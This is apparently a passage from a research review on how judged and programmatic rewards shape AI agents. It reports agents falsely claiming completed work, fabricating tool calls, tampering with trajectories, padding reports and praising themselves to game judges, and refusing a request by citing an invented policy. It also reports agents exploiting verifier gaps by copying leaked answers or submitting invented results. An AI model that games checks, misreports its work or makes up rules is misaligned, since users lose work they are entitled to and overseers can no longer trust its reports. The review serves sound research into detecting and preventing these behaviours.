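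The experiment proposed in the previous section, which trains four copies of one policy under different rewards, could measure this with little extra work. The developer would run each copy on held-out tasks, including some that cannot be completed, and count how many failed attempts end in a success claim. If judges credit false claims, the copy trained with the judge that reads the whole trajectory should make more of them than the other copies. If all four copies make false claims as often as the starting policy, the habit came from earlier training.

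### Mistaken belief or knowing misstatement?

A false completion claim can be an honest error. The agent may have misread a tool's output or received an incorrect success message. The claim can also contradict information in the agent's context, which is stronger, though still indirect, evidence that the agent knew it was false.

Studies differ in how well they can separate mistaken reports from knowingly false ones. Yin and colleagues call a run a "belief failure" when the agent declares it finished although a required change is missing, but the label describes only the outcome, not what the agent believed. In one typical case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order. Nothing in its context showed that the return had failed. Chen and colleagues also warn that a wrong report does not identify its internal cause.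 Their agents see only camera images and get no confirmation that an action worked, so a false report may be a perception error.

*DecepEval* gives the agent the relevant facts. For example, a tool might report that a file does not exist, and a language-model judge then checks whether the agent claims to have downloaded it. The judge agreed with a majority of human annotators on 97 of 100 cases. Xu and colleagues compared each task with a version that kept the same facts but added pressure, an incentive, weak oversight or conflicting goals.

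Under these conditions, the rate of misrepresentation in tool reports rose from 2.2% to 36.8% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 23.75% to 80.63% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lack of ability cannot easily explain these increases, since the evidence was the same in both versions. However, some of the added instructions might make an agent less careful with the facts, so the extra false statements may not all have been deliberate.

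Agents can also fail to use a fact that is in their context. In the file reviews, they sometimes missed a planted defect even when all the evidence for it was there. Some false claims that contradict the transcript could be the same kind of failure.

GPT-5.6-sol was tested in both studies. Under the neutral conditions of *DecepEval*, it misrepresented tool results in 2.2% of tasks. In the file reviews, it falsely claimed a complete review in 58% of the incomplete ones. The size of this difference means little, because the benchmarks use different tasks and judges, and *DecepEval* counts all tasks while the file-review figure counts only incomplete reviews. But a missing file in *DecepEval* produces an error message, whereas a file that the agent never opened leaves nothing in the transcript. To report that it skipped a file, the agent has to compare the files it was given with the files it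 read. It may claim a complete review without making that comparison, in which case it has neither concluded that the review was complete nor deliberately lied.

Greenblatt similarly found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. So the agent could retrieve the information, but he does not know whether it was using that information when it wrote its report. The question may also have prompted the agent to check for the first time.

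Greenblatt found a case closer to a knowing misstatement when he set up a program that let the agent stop only after writing a specific sentence confirming that its work was thorough and every checklist item was complete. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false, and Redwood Research describes the statement as clearly a lie. Elsewhere in the same piece, Greenblatt writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, so he does not treat the example as settled.

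Fabricated records are harder to explain as mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, which evaluates AI agents. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their trajectories, and some tested ways of tampering with those trajectories. This was an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary false completion claim is deliberate.

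## What do judged rewards do to the final report?

A judge that reads the final report can reward its length, its layout and the number of things it asserts, as well as a claim of success. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer a question in one response without tools, so the answer is all of the work. A few studies train research agents, which search for sources and then write a long report with citations.

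### Why checklists reward longer answers

When a judge scores a long answer with a rubric, the reward is usually the share of the total weight w that the met criteria carry (s is 1 for a met criterion and 0 otherwise):

R = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Rubric criteria can be presence-based, requiring the answer to include something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, or absence-based, requiring it to leave something out, such as invented eligibility rules. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a collection of prompts with model-written rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The researchers attribute this imbalance to the difficulty of listing every way an answer might be padded, overconfident or subtly false, compared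 with listing the facts it should contain.

Suppose the model adds one sentence to its answer. The expected change in reward is

ΔR = (Σ wⱼpⱼ − Σ wₖqₖ) / Σ w

The sum over j covers the presence-based criteria that the answer does not yet meet, and pⱼ is the chance that the new sentence meets criterion j. The sum over k covers the absence-based criteria that the answer still satisfies, and qₖ is the chance that the sentence breaks criterion k. Before training, the model in this study met 27.6% of the presence-based weight and 51.6% of the absence-based weight, so the most that extra content could gain or lose was

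gain: 0.902 × (1 − 0.276) = 65% of the total weight

loss: 0.086 × 0.516 = 4% of the total weight

The formula does not include length, and on average an extra sentence raises the reward unless it is about fifteen times as likely to break an absence-based criterion as to meet a presence-based one.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to write research plans, which became much longer in early runs. The paper notes that a longer plan is more likely to address more rubric items, and that language-model judges tend to prefer longer text. A perfect judge would remove the preference for longer text, but longer plans would still be more likely to address more rubric items.

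*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how a rubric reward changed when researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the last two changes are within the noise. An answer that left out the most important advice but named one more item would therefore have scored higher.

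### What a weak judge credits

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

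A rising reward can come from better answers or from gaming. To tell these apart, every 25 training steps the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. The table shows that share and how each training judge compared with the panel on the untrained model's answers.

| Run | Agreement with panel | Share of all criteria wrongly credited | New credits the panel rejected | Growth in answer length |
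|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1× |
| Medical, strong judge | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend | 2.8× |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4× |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend | 1.6× |

In the medical domain, the weak judge wrongly credited about one criterion in ten on ordinary answers. But of the credits the policy gained in its first 25 steps, almost four in ten were wrong. A judge's overall error rate therefore understates how much of what the policy learns will be wrong. Similarly, in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation.

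The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's leveled off. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, which the researchers scored with a different model, the score of the policy trained under the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.316. Medical runs under the weak judge with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same pattern, with the rejected share starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points.

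Part of the climb could come from how the measure works. Once a policy stops making real progress, few correct new credits remain, so the wrong ones form a larger share even if their number stays constant. The figures for the strong judge are also uncertain, because the panel was not clearly the better grader. Against pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 80, while the three panel members scored 79 to 81. Requiring all three panel judges to agree makes a mistaken rejection less likely but does not rule it out. Each configuration ran only once.

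The researchers then looked at why the training judges had accepted 53,447 criteria that the panel rejected. They had one model describe each error and another sort the descriptions into three types of similar size:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them, for example two of three required examples.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge credits a statement that the answer never makes, or credits a recommendation although the required reason for it is missing.
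- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or simply the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both, in both domains and throughout training. Partial credit was the largest group, even though the judges were instructed to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. All three types let an answer earn credit by touching on a subject, so a policy that briefly mentions more subjects collects more of these errors.

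An agent could exploit a judge in the same way through its final report. If a rubric asks whether the agent "ran the test suite and fixed the failures it found", a judge that gives partial credit may accept a report that mentions only running the tests. If the judge doesn't check the trajectory, even the claim that the agent ran the tests may be false. This is an extrapolation from the medical and science results, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this setting.

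### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A stronger judge did not solve the problem. After the medical run with the strong judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the final model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. But the same three frontier models preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts when they rated the answers without a rubric. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

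| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The instructions for the rubric-free judges probably contributed to this result, because the judges had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer and score conciseness as one of five qualities. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine with a different policy, Qwen3-4B, and two different judges. With no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

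The gains by type of criterion show what the model had learned to add.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
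| Leaves something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Scores improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, many of which a model can meet by adding a line that advises the reader to see a doctor. Among the criteria about content, scores improved least on those for specific facts, although these carried half the weight. The model has to know a fact to state it, whereas it can use the same disclaimer for almost any medical question.

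The answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more factual claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts across checkpoints so that differences in prompt difficulty would not distort the comparison. Answers that met more of the presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false barely correlated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). Meeting the absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

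The longer answers contained more false claims because they made more claims overall, not because a larger share were wrong. Someone acting on the report therefore has more statements to check and more errors to find. These findings are correlations.

### Is length itself the problem?

Two later experiments changed the reward to test the explanation. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the usual rubric reward as a measure of recall, meaning how much of the desired content the answer covers. They add a measure of precision, meaning the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines the two, and when both have equal weight it is

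F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of them useful and correct, and covers half of the rubric. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.50, and its F is 0.62. If the model adds ten more sentences, two of them useful, and coverage rises to 0.55, the usual reward goes up. But precision falls to 0.5, and F falls to 0.52.

With the same starting model and medical prompts as the Scale AI study, the combined reward gave about the same rubric coverage as the usual coverage-only reward, with answers 2.6 times shorter. Most of the extra length under the coverage-only reward therefore added no coverage. In comparisons against the untrained model, the policy trained on coverage alone won 10.6% and the one trained on the combined reward won 68.0%. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions, which lean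 toward concise answers, so the win rates do too.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points to a different cause. After training, its policy wrote answers four times as long as before. Coverage of the HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. When the researchers cut the answers by 42%, the score on the physician criteria did not change.

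They blame the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. When they kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, the policy recovered a third of the loss. The evidence against length as a cause is weaker than it seems. An answer four times as long as the original is still 2.3 times as long after a 42% cut, so a referral could still be hard to find in it. Both experiments indicate that the reward gave the model no reason to leave anything out.

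The effect reverses when a reward mostly penalizes. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward that punished unsupported statements but ignored missing content raised Qwen3-4B's grounding accuracy from 0.214 to 0.412 and cut its rubric coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. Another model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, because a short answer is less likely to contain an unsupported sentence. Judged rewards can therefore lead to reports with more or less content, depending on whether the criteria mostly reward content or mostly penalize it.

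### Layout, vocabulary and self-assessment

A policy can also raise its judged score without adding any content. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found such a case by accident while training four small models on four mixtures of rewards to teach them when to decline a question. One of the rewards came from GPT-4o, which compared the model's answer to a trivia question with the correct answer. In one of the 16 runs, which trained a Qwen3-4B model only on that reward, judged accuracy on a separate test, SimpleQA, rose from about 5% to about 95% in a few hundred steps.

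At the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of this model's answers to a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions as correct, although only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su does not explain why this figure is so much lower than the training curve. The model had learned to format its answers with headers, bold text, bullet points and "Key context" sections, which it often filled with invented background. On HotpotQA, the question set used in training, 59% of its answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Grading the same answers five times gave nearly identical results, so the judge's errors were systematic rather than random.

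Su then asked GPT-4o to add structure to the other models' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. The model whose answers were already formatted gained 10 points on SimpleQA and lost 4 on HotpotQA. Its accuracy fell on both benchmarks when a second model did the reformatting. The test is valid only if the reformatting model never added a correct answer that it knew. Counting how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer would show whether it did.

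Su replaced the judge's long instructions, which had many worked examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the answer means the same as the reference. The behavior has not appeared in any run since. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it had appeared in only one of the 12 runs that used the trivia judge. If every later run had the same 1-in-12 chance of showing it, the chance of never seeing it would fall below 5% only after 35 runs, and Su reports only that there were many later runs.

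Any process that keeps whatever scores well can game a judge by finding its preferred vocabulary, even without training the model. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran a contract-review system with prompt optimization, in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. One judge checked whether the agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favored. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. Both percentages rest on a small number of verdicts, because each compliance suite that used this kind of judge had fewer than 20 cases.

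Training against a more careful judge can produce stranger habits. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason first. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. They then trained three chat models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these smaller judges and scored the results with the reference judge. The distilled judges in the table were also trained to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning.

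| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's score for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | high |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | low by the end |

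Most policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Bigger judges only delayed this. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge, slightly raised its agreement with the reference judge but did not prevent the gaming. This agreement predicted little about how the trained policies would score. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained against them ended up at opposite ends of the reference judge's scale.

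The high scores did not reflect good answers. The researchers read over 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B distilled judge and found the same strategy throughout. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. The reference judge kept accepting such outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target them.

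The distilled judges learned from the reference judge's reasoning and may have inherited its weaknesses, which would explain why outputs that fooled them also fooled the reference judge. But that can't be the whole explanation. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judges, the same policy scored 89.6, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The other two chat models did not reach that level, so the trick also depended on the starting model.

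Here the useful part of the answer shrank to a refusal, and the model filled the rest with an assessment of itself. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy against a distilled judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy learned to praise itself repeatedly and to invent extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's. Self-praise was also one of the preferences planted in CHERRL. All of these behaviors fit naturally into an agent's final report, since readers expect it to include the agent's view of its own work.

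### Research agents that write reports

Developers increasingly train report-writing agents with rubrics, according to *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to derive the rubric and the question from the same body of evidence. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that can search the web, open pages and look up scientific papers. The agent first imitated trajectories written by GPT-5, then trained with GRPO on the scores that GPT-4.1-mini gave its final answers. Throughout training, another model compared several of the agent's attempts at the same question, along with the material they had retrieved, and added new scoring criteria.

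Across four benchmarks of long answers, the average score rose from 53.9 after imitation to 65.6 after reinforcement learning, and the reports became more comprehensive and better cited. The benchmarks also use rubrics, which people wrote or checked, so the improvement is in the same kind of coverage that training rewarded. These scores do not show whether the reports grew longer or held more claims per page, and none of the length measurements above comes from an agent with tools.

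The quality of the rubric affected the scores. In shorter runs of 500 steps, a general rubric shared by all questions raised the score on a benchmark of scientific literature reviews, which also grades citations, from 73.4 to 80.6. It lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Rubrics written after a web search did as well on the literature reviews and kept scores roughly the same on two of the others. Shao and colleagues also found that higher rewards in training did not always come with better benchmark results.

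In their one example of gaming in the reports themselves, an agent can copy retrieved text word for word, because a copied sentence is certain to match its source, which raises citation precision. The system counters this by writing negative criteria when it detects such behavior, which adds some of the absence-based weight that the RubricHub rubrics mostly lacked.

### When a longer report is a better one

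Some gains in length are not gaming, because rubrics list content that somebody wants. In the Scale AI study, even judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete. On HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the policy trained with the strong judge improved by almost half.

The preference for shorter answers also varies by subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its comparison without a rubric in four domains. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

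| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

For writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time. For science, they disagreed almost completely, so whether training seemed to improve the model depended on the judge. No people made these comparisons, so we can't tell which judge a scientist would agree with.

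Penalizing length can also reduce quality. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning and answers both became much longer after training with rubrics. A penalty on reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens made the reasoning much shorter, but accuracy fell from 24.6 to 20.91. The reader of a report doesn't need to see that reasoning. The research-plan study allowed unlimited reasoning and penalized only final plans that exceeded a strict length limit.

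An agent's report also has reason to be long because an honest account of incomplete work takes more words than "Done". Agents in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues often did not mention what they had left undone, and a reward for brevity could encourage such omissions. A presence-based criterion could help, such as one requiring the agent to name every file it did not open. The judge would have to compare the list with the trajectory, since otherwise a plausible but false list would earn the same credit as a true one.

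### Reports under test-only training

In theory, a reward that depends only on tests puts no systematic pressure on the closing message. The available measurements cover only the total length of a response, and the results are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained only on whether its final answer was right wrote shorter and shorter responses until they were nearly empty. Adding a rubric for the reasoning, without a limit on length, made the responses grow until they became unstable. But *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes growing responses as a common failure of reinforcement learning, not only of training with judges.

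Both effects are mostly about reasoning, which can affect whether the answer is right. The longer trajectories in the unit-test run by Raoof and colleagues don't show what happens to the final report either, because the token counts don't separate out the closing message.

There is weak evidence that training on short, checkable answers leaves agents poor at writing reports. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, two 7-billion-parameter agents trained to find short answers, Search-R1 and ASearcher, averaged 14.9 and 10.3 on the four long-answer benchmarks when asked for full reports. Qwen3-8B with search tools and no further training averaged 31.9. However, the three agents don't all share a base model, and Search-R1 and ASearcher don't write citations, which one of the benchmarks grades. Two other agents trained mainly on short answers, WebExplorer-8B and the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch,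 scored 44.4 and 50.0. Training on short answers may not make agents worse at writing reports, even if it doesn't teach them how.

Raoof and colleagues already have trajectories from before and after training on the same benchmark tasks, for both the unit-test run and the LLM-verifier run. They could measure the effect on reports without any new training by counting the words, headings and claims in the closing messages and checking each claim against the tool outputs, although the two runs would still differ in their tasks.

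## What habits do gaps in programmatic checkers teach?

When a checker examines only the result, an agent can exploit the checker's mistakes only through that result. The checker may accept wrong work because its tests cover only part of what the task requires, or reject correct work because it tests for something the task doesn't require.

### Tests that miss the same bug every time

Studies of unreliable rewards usually flip some verdicts at random, and random mistakes largely cancel out over a training run. A test suite's mistakes don't cancel out, because a suite that misses a bug rewards the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how such mistakes affect training.

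Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model that writes a single response and uses no tools. The training data were 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per exercise. A second set of runs differed only in taking its reward from MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and specified the main analyses in writing before collecting the data.

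The policy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other policy. When both were scored with the extra tests on 292 exercises that neither had trained on, it scored 0.20 points lower, with an upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap at 95% confidence. The weak tests inflated the reward without making the model measurably worse.

Zhang could predict before training which exercises would produce false rewards. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each exercise and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 exercises flagged this way, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Two other small models gave similar results.

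| Starting model | Rank correlation between forecast and false rewards | Gap between flagged and other exercises | False positives that really were wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

The last column is well below 100% because the extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model and found that in just over half, the program was not clearly wrong. Some extra tests rejected correct code, others used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, and some programs timed out. The share classified as real bugs started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang refined the classification rules. The Llama figure has had the least scrutiny.

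The false rewards did not grow into a habit. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded attempts in both the first and last quarters of training. Zhang also ran the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the Llama runs were too noisy to rule out a modest rise. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 most persistent sources of false reward, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong answers as among the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the weak tests select errors the model already makes and do not teach it new ones.

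The policy had a chance to learn these errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted answer, every accepted answer was a false positive, so the update reinforced only wrong answers. This had little effect, likely because the policy could not reuse the errors, as with the accidental passes in Deng and colleagues' runs. In the largest source of false reward, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

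These were short exercises and small models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write much larger programs, where people often review only the tests. According to Zhang, it found that the gap between passing the tests and meeting the specification widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

### Checks that test the examples and not the rule

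Some shortcuts work on every task of a certain kind. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and their cars, each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels. For example, a train might be eastbound if it has a red car. The usual checker applies the submitted rule to the same trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. A model can therefore pass every time by listing the eastbound trains by name, even though the list could not classify a new train.

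To expose the shortcut, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave their colors and other properties alone, and apply the submitted rule again. A rule about red cars still works, whereas a list that names "train0" fails because no train has that name anymore. Write C(H, T) for the checker's verdict, 1 or 0, on answer H to puzzle T, and T′ for the renamed puzzle. An answer is a shortcut if

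C(H, T) = 1 and C(H, T′) = 0

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the usual check and the other from the check on the renamed puzzle, each worth up to 10 points. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until around step 250. The usual score then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. If a puzzle earns either 0 or 10 points, roughly 35% of attempts were earning their reward with a shortcut. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

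This is the clearest evidence that a gap in a checker can create a habit, although it comes from one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, with a model that uses no tools. It also fits the earlier arithmetic. The checker always accepts a list, so f = 1 in f − q, and the list becomes more common on any puzzle the policy does not already solve every time. The same trick also works on the next puzzle, unlike Zhang's wrong programs.

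Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest quarter solved properly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
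| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |

Models took 458 shortcuts in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with programmatic rewards. But OLMo-3 had such training and took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took some. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

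Helff and colleagues list the Ministral models as trained with judged rewards but not programmatic ones, which would make them the most useful comparison. But only 47% to 61% of the models' answers had valid syntax, so many could not have passed either check.

In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but was really a list of individual cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may reward concealment. But the usual checker also accepts an undisguised list, so it gives no extra reward for disguising it. The model may simply have been following the instruction to write a rule.

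### How often agents take shortcuts

An agent with tools can also search its surroundings for the answer, or change the code that measures its work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released up to 2025 on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The environment copied common practice in public benchmarks and had no deliberately added weaknesses, but shortcuts were still available. In one case, an agent found a file of precomputed answers near the task files and copied them. In another, an agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the submission check, saw that it required only certain numbers and a model file, and submitted invented numbers and an empty file.

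Each task had a standard version and a harder version with the same shortcuts. Solving the harder version without a shortcut took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard one. The table shows how often five of the models took a shortcut.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
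| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder tasks. When agents had to complete several steps in a row, the shortcut rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result they could not check for themselves.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by imitation and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from the base model. R1-Zero took shortcuts more than 20 times as often. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the whole later stage of training differed. The comparison also can't separate the effects of programmatic rewards from those of judged ones.

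Thaman restricted access to files, varied intermediate results and made the checks stricter. These changes reduced the average rate of shortcut-taking from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents could evidently do most of the tasks without shortcuts.

The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on how tempting the shortcut is. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they recognized as invalid. The tasks were synthetic and the shortcuts raised the score directly, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary work.

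These tests all examined finished models, so they don't show when the habit began. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes shortcuts that agents took while being trained on a mixture of tasks. Some agents recovered the official fix for a bug from the project's version history. Others copied the function they were supposed to write from a duplicate elsewhere on the machine. In response, the developers deleted the duplicates and the revealing history, and protected the test files.

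Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how much such leaks can inflate a score. After it sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score on a coding benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

Adding tests would not have helped here, because a copied fix is correct and passes them all. The tests check the final state, which doesn't show how the agent got the answer. Not every policy looks for such gaps, though. EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned to exploit tests very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

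### Checkers that reject right answers

A checker that is too strict can also shape behavior, because the update rule treats a rejected right answer exactly like a wrong one. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three are right in the form the checker expects, two are right in another form, and three are wrong. The checker accepts three, so q = 3/8, and the formula for pass-or-fail rewards gives

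each accepted attempt: +1.21

each rejected attempt, right or wrong: −0.72

Training therefore penalizes the alternative solution as much as the mistakes. If this happens consistently, the policy should learn to follow requirements that no user set.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common such strictness is in checkers written by models, which are increasingly used for training tasks. They gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks and asked for a program that would accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. They then ran each checker on hidden examples of both. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. The problem was worst on tasks that change an environment's state, such as updating a customer's account, where the average checker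 accepted 27.7% of valid solutions, compared with 79.2% on tasks that only require the right tool calls.

Yin and colleagues traced some of these rejections to particular conditions in the code. One checker for a banking task omitted a harmless lookup from its list of permitted tools, so it rejected every solution that used the lookup. A checker for a retail task identified office products by keyword and missed the headphones. Other checkers accepted a currency in only one notation, or rejected a bug fix for changing a file that the task allowed the agent to change.

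The models tested their own checkers, but often on solutions that made the same assumption. In other cases they ran out of budget for running code before any valid solution passed.

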